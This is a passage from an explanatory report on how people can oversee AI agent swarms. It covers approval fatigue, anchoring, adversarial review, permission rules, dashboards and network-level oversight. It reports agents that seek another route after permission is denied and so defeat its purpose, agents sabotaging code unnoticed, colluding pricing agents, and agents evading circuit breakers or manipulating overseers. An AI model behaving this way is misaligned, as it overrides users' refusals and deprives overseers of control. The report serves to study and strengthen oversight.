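|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instruction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

More information clearly helped. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but with 20 people in each group, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Participants also had more reason to be suspicious than most officials, who would rarely see an unsafe request. The software that writes such a statement can also miss violations. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89% of them, so a reviewer who relied on it would get no warning about the rest.

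Human approval becomes a formality when approval requests are frequent and hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions went through automatically, for example because the user had switched off approval requests. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do.

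*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common remedy. Software sorts actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone could reverse them, then blocks forbidden ones, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. If the categories are too coarse, the software blocks safe actions, and if they are too fine, they need ongoing maintenance.

### Deciding before seeing the agents' answer

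In the second arrangement, the official records a judgement before opening the swarm's analysis. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see. The official can't repeat nine hours of analysis, but could spend ten minutes writing down a provisional verdict, the main reasons for it and the questions the analysis should answer.

Evidence that people are more accurate when they make their own assessment before seeing the AI system's is weak. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, clinicians scored 75% on diagnostic cases without AI. Those who made their own assessment first scored 82%, those who saw the AI system's first scored 85%, and the AI system alone scored 87%. The overall difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but clinicians who saw the AI system's assessment first scored about 9 points higher on the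 final diagnosis and next steps.

People who decide before seeing AI advice still change their minds, but sometimes too little. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, AI support raised clinicians' accuracy on difficult kidney cases from 37% to 58%. The model alone scored 77%, so clinicians must have rejected a lot of correct advice. The advice rarely turned a correct first answer into a wrong one. Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) moved about halfway from their own estimate towards the AI system's, and further under time pressure. At that rate, an official who expected the hedgerow scheme to cost £10 million and then saw an estimate of £20 million would settle on about £15 million, whichever figure was more accurate.

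Stronger reasons for officials to decide before reading the swarm's analysis are that they get practice and leave a record of their initial verdicts. If an official changes 30 verdicts out of 100 after reading the analysis, the ministry can later check which changes were improvements. The record is worthless if officials type a few words just to unlock the analysis, which is more likely when they have only twenty minutes for the whole decision.

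### Hearing the best case against a recommendation

A third option is to have one agent make the strongest case against the recommendation and attach the records that support that case. The official then has to read both cases and check the evidence they disagree about. For the hedgerow scheme, this could mean looking at the tenancy records, which would take far less time than rereading the whole analysis.

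The debate and quiz experiments described earlier support this arrangement, though they tested questions of fact rather than policy advice. A study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggests what the official should see. They showed 12 people an agent's finished work as a flowchart of its steps, as an answer with citations, or as a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found the most errors with the list and the fewest with the flowchart. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task reasonably. An opposing agent should therefore challenge assumptions, such as that every farmer who applies is free to plant, rather than describe how the swarm worked.

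Even a good display can make people too confident in an agent's work. The researchers used their findings to design a new interface and tested it on another 12 people, who found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. An official who sees that one agent has already argued against the scheme might likewise assume that someone has dealt with the problems.

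Objections become a formality if every analysis comes with one. An agent told to object will always find something to say, and an official who has read many weak objections will probably skip the next. The ministry could limit objections to those that would change the verdict if they were right, and count how often an objection does change it. The orchestrator should also avoid reporting how many agents agree, because agreement can sway people without giving them new evidence.

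### Making agents stop and ask

Under the fourth arrangement, people decide in advance when agents have to stop and consult them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys the triggers that products use. Some products let an agent work freely inside a closed environment and interrupt the user only when the agent needs to reach outside it. A ministry could also require agents to stop when a decision calls for judgement, for example if two of their goals conflict or the recommendation depends on a figure nobody has checked.

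Agents may not need to ask for help often to benefit from it. Mozannar and colleagues tested their prototype with a simulated user, a language model that had hints about how to solve each task. With this user's help, the success rate on 162 research questions rose from 30% to 52%, although the agents asked for help in only 10% of tasks. The simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, so the agents' requests don't explain the whole improvement. A real official would respond more slowly and might not know the answer.

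It is hard to say when agents should ask a person for help. The prototype asks only after its agents have failed, but people who tried it wanted it to ask more questions when a request was vague. The researchers say they have no clear signal for when to interrupt.

People also avoid committing to firm rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. Some approved each action, some had a model review the actions, and some set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories, such as spending money and deleting things.

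The standing rules protected people least. The share of unrequested actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than with individual approval and 14.5 points lower than with the model. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent acted, and then they usually approved. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under standing rules, people had personally approved 133. The three designs differed in several ways, so the study doesn't show exactly why the rules did worse. But if the official never wants agents to contact farmers, the rule should be "never" rather than "ask".

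A refusal may not stop an agent from pursuing the same goal, either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another route when a user denies them permission. That helps if the user objected only to the route. But if the official refused to let the agent email farmers because they should not hear about the scheme yet, an agent that posts the news on a website instead complies with the wording of the refusal and defeats its purpose.

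Anthropic describes a way to learn from experience which decisions need a person. One of its teams at first reviewed every decision its agents made and marked those that needed human judgement. The team then taught the agents to bring similar decisions to people in batches, with enough context to answer them quickly. Other teams limit how much work agents do in a day so that people can keep up with reviewing it and maintain their own skills. This is Anthropic's account of its own practice, and it includes no measurements of whether the agents raised the right decisions.

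### Interfaces for following several agents

All these arrangements are harder to use when the official has several agents, because the official can miss a question from one while reading another's work. Magentic-UI puts a red dot on each task that needs the user's attention. Most study participants understood the dot, but some found it hard to return to a task and work out what had happened.

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate system for programmers. It helps them divide work among agents, logs what each agent does, and shows on a dashboard which agents are working, finished or waiting for an answer. Sixteen developers each spent 20 minutes on a set of tasks with the system and 20 minutes on a similar set without it. With it, they completed 63% more tasks per minute, and the most agents they ran at once averaged 3.3, compared with 2.3 without it.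 They were also much more aware of when an agent had finished or needed them.

But the developers did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. The researchers also left code review out of the exercise, so the faster pace does not account for the time needed to check the work properly. This matters because Long and colleagues cite a study in which 94% of developers failed to notice sabotage an agent had put into their code. Even when a monitor warned them, 56% accepted it.

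*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people understood what agents had done. Its interface shows each agent at a desk in a cartoon office, with timelines and previews of the agent's files. Eight people answered questions about agents' work in an average of 90 seconds with this interface, compared with 145 seconds with an existing dashboard. They were right 93% of the time with the new interface and 80% with the dashboard, although one very low dashboard score accounts for part of the difference. The study used records of finished work, so it did not test whether people could correct agents that were still running.

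*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) proposes an interface for guiding several agents under an orchestrator and describes human oversight of such groups as underexplored. The later studies have made it easier to see what agents are doing but provide little evidence that people using several agents judge the work better.

### Overseeing a whole network

The first four arrangements rely on someone who uses the agents. In the fifth, separate bodies oversee a network of agents that belong to many owners. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, that such oversight may become necessary even if no single agent is especially powerful.

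They start from the fact that agents have different skills and tools, and that a cheap specialist is often better value than the most capable model. Standard protocols let agents find and hire one another. One might gather company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse the trends, to produce together a financial report that none could have written alone. If enough agents combine in enough ways, general intelligence could emerge across the network. No developer would have built it, so none would have tested it before release, and there might be no clear moment when it arrived.

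More capable single models make this route to general intelligence less necessary, but the proposed safeguards do not depend on it. Even quite limited agents can collude, as the price-setting agents did. Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence:

- **Market rules.** Every agent has an identity linked to a legal owner, and may have to put down a deposit that it loses if it causes harm. Circuit breakers slow or stop trading when activity jumps suddenly.
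- **Standards for each agent.** An agent has to resist manipulation and stop when an authorised person tells it to.
- **Monitoring.** Software watches for signs such as a group of agents gathering resources, while several independent bodies of trained people investigate and intervene.
- **Regulation.** Law and insurance settle who pays for harm, and governments coordinate across borders.

If the nurseries' agents raised their prices together, a body that could see the whole market might notice the pattern, suspend automatic pricing and investigate. Its staff would not have to read every agent's work, but they would need to decide what counts as suspicious and when automatic pricing can safely resume. Deciding when to resume may be harder, because everyone who loses money during the pause will want it to end.

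The paper warns that human oversight could become a formality. Agents may interact too often for people to check, and capable agents might overwhelm or manipulate their overseers. Agents that know a circuit breaker's threshold can stay just below it, so the researchers want some triggers to be secret. Companies or agents might also capture the central bodies, which would then protect those they were supposed to restrain.

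Many of the measures do not exist yet, and nobody has tested them together. Financial markets use circuit breakers, which is some evidence that the idea is practical. But an abnormal share price is easier to define than an abnormal conversation between agents.

### Protecting attention and skill

Even the best arrangement will fail if the official is exhausted or no longer understands farming. Mitchell and colleagues therefore also recommend breaks, shorter shifts and moving people between tasks. Reviewers should know the subject, should not benefit when an analysis passes, and should not have targets for how many they approve.

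Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people preserve their skills by regularly doing the underlying work without AI. If a hedgerow analysis takes about a day, doing one a month unaided would take up 12 of the official's working days each year, or about 5% of their time.

They also suggest measuring how well oversight works. A ministry could check whether officials spend less time on each analysis while approving just as many, or plant known errors and see who catches them. Planted errors give the most direct evidence, but a ministry would need a lot of them. If it plants an error in one of every 20 analyses, an official who reads two analyses a day will see ten errors in 100 working days. Catching five of the ten would be consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%. The ministry could judge the arrangement sooner by pooling results from many officials, which would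 also ease Mitchell and colleagues' worry that managers will use such data to monitor staff.

Researchers have tested only some of these ideas on people working with AI. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands showed that planted errors can reveal poor oversight, but it did not show that planting them improves oversight. The evidence for breaks, rotation and unaided practice comes mainly from other kinds of work. Mitchell and colleagues report no experiment and call for others to evaluate the proposals. They also acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI, so a ministry may have to justify these measures to the staff they are meant to help.

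### Matching the arrangement to the decision

**Fast decisions** leave no time for a person to usefully approve each one. People should instead set firm limits beforehand, have software stop the agents if they exceed those limits, and review what happened afterwards. Within the limits, the agents' judgement replaces human judgement, so a ministry should use this arrangement only where it is willing to accept that.

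**Frequent decisions** need clear rules about what agents may always or never do. The remaining questions should be grouped so that the official can answer them together. The official could also judge a random sample of cases before seeing the agents' answers, which would provide practice and a measure of quality without a full review of every case.

**Reversible decisions** can go ahead without approval if someone checks the results in time to undo them. But steps that are easy to reverse one at a time can be hard to reverse together. The ministry can apologise for one mistaken letter to a farmer, but 4,000 such letters are in effect a public announcement, which is harder to retract. The condition for stopping the agents should therefore depend on the running total of actions as well as on each action.

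People should spend the most time on disputed decisions. The official should first approve the plan, because it determines which questions the agents ask. The official should then record a first view before reading the strongest case on the other side. Disputes about values should go to a group of affected people.

The hedgerow scheme is disputed and hard to reverse once farmers have planted, but nobody has to decide it in an afternoon. The official would need perhaps an hour or two for these steps instead of twenty minutes. They could find that time only if the ministry used lighter checks for routine analyses or asked the swarm for fewer of them.
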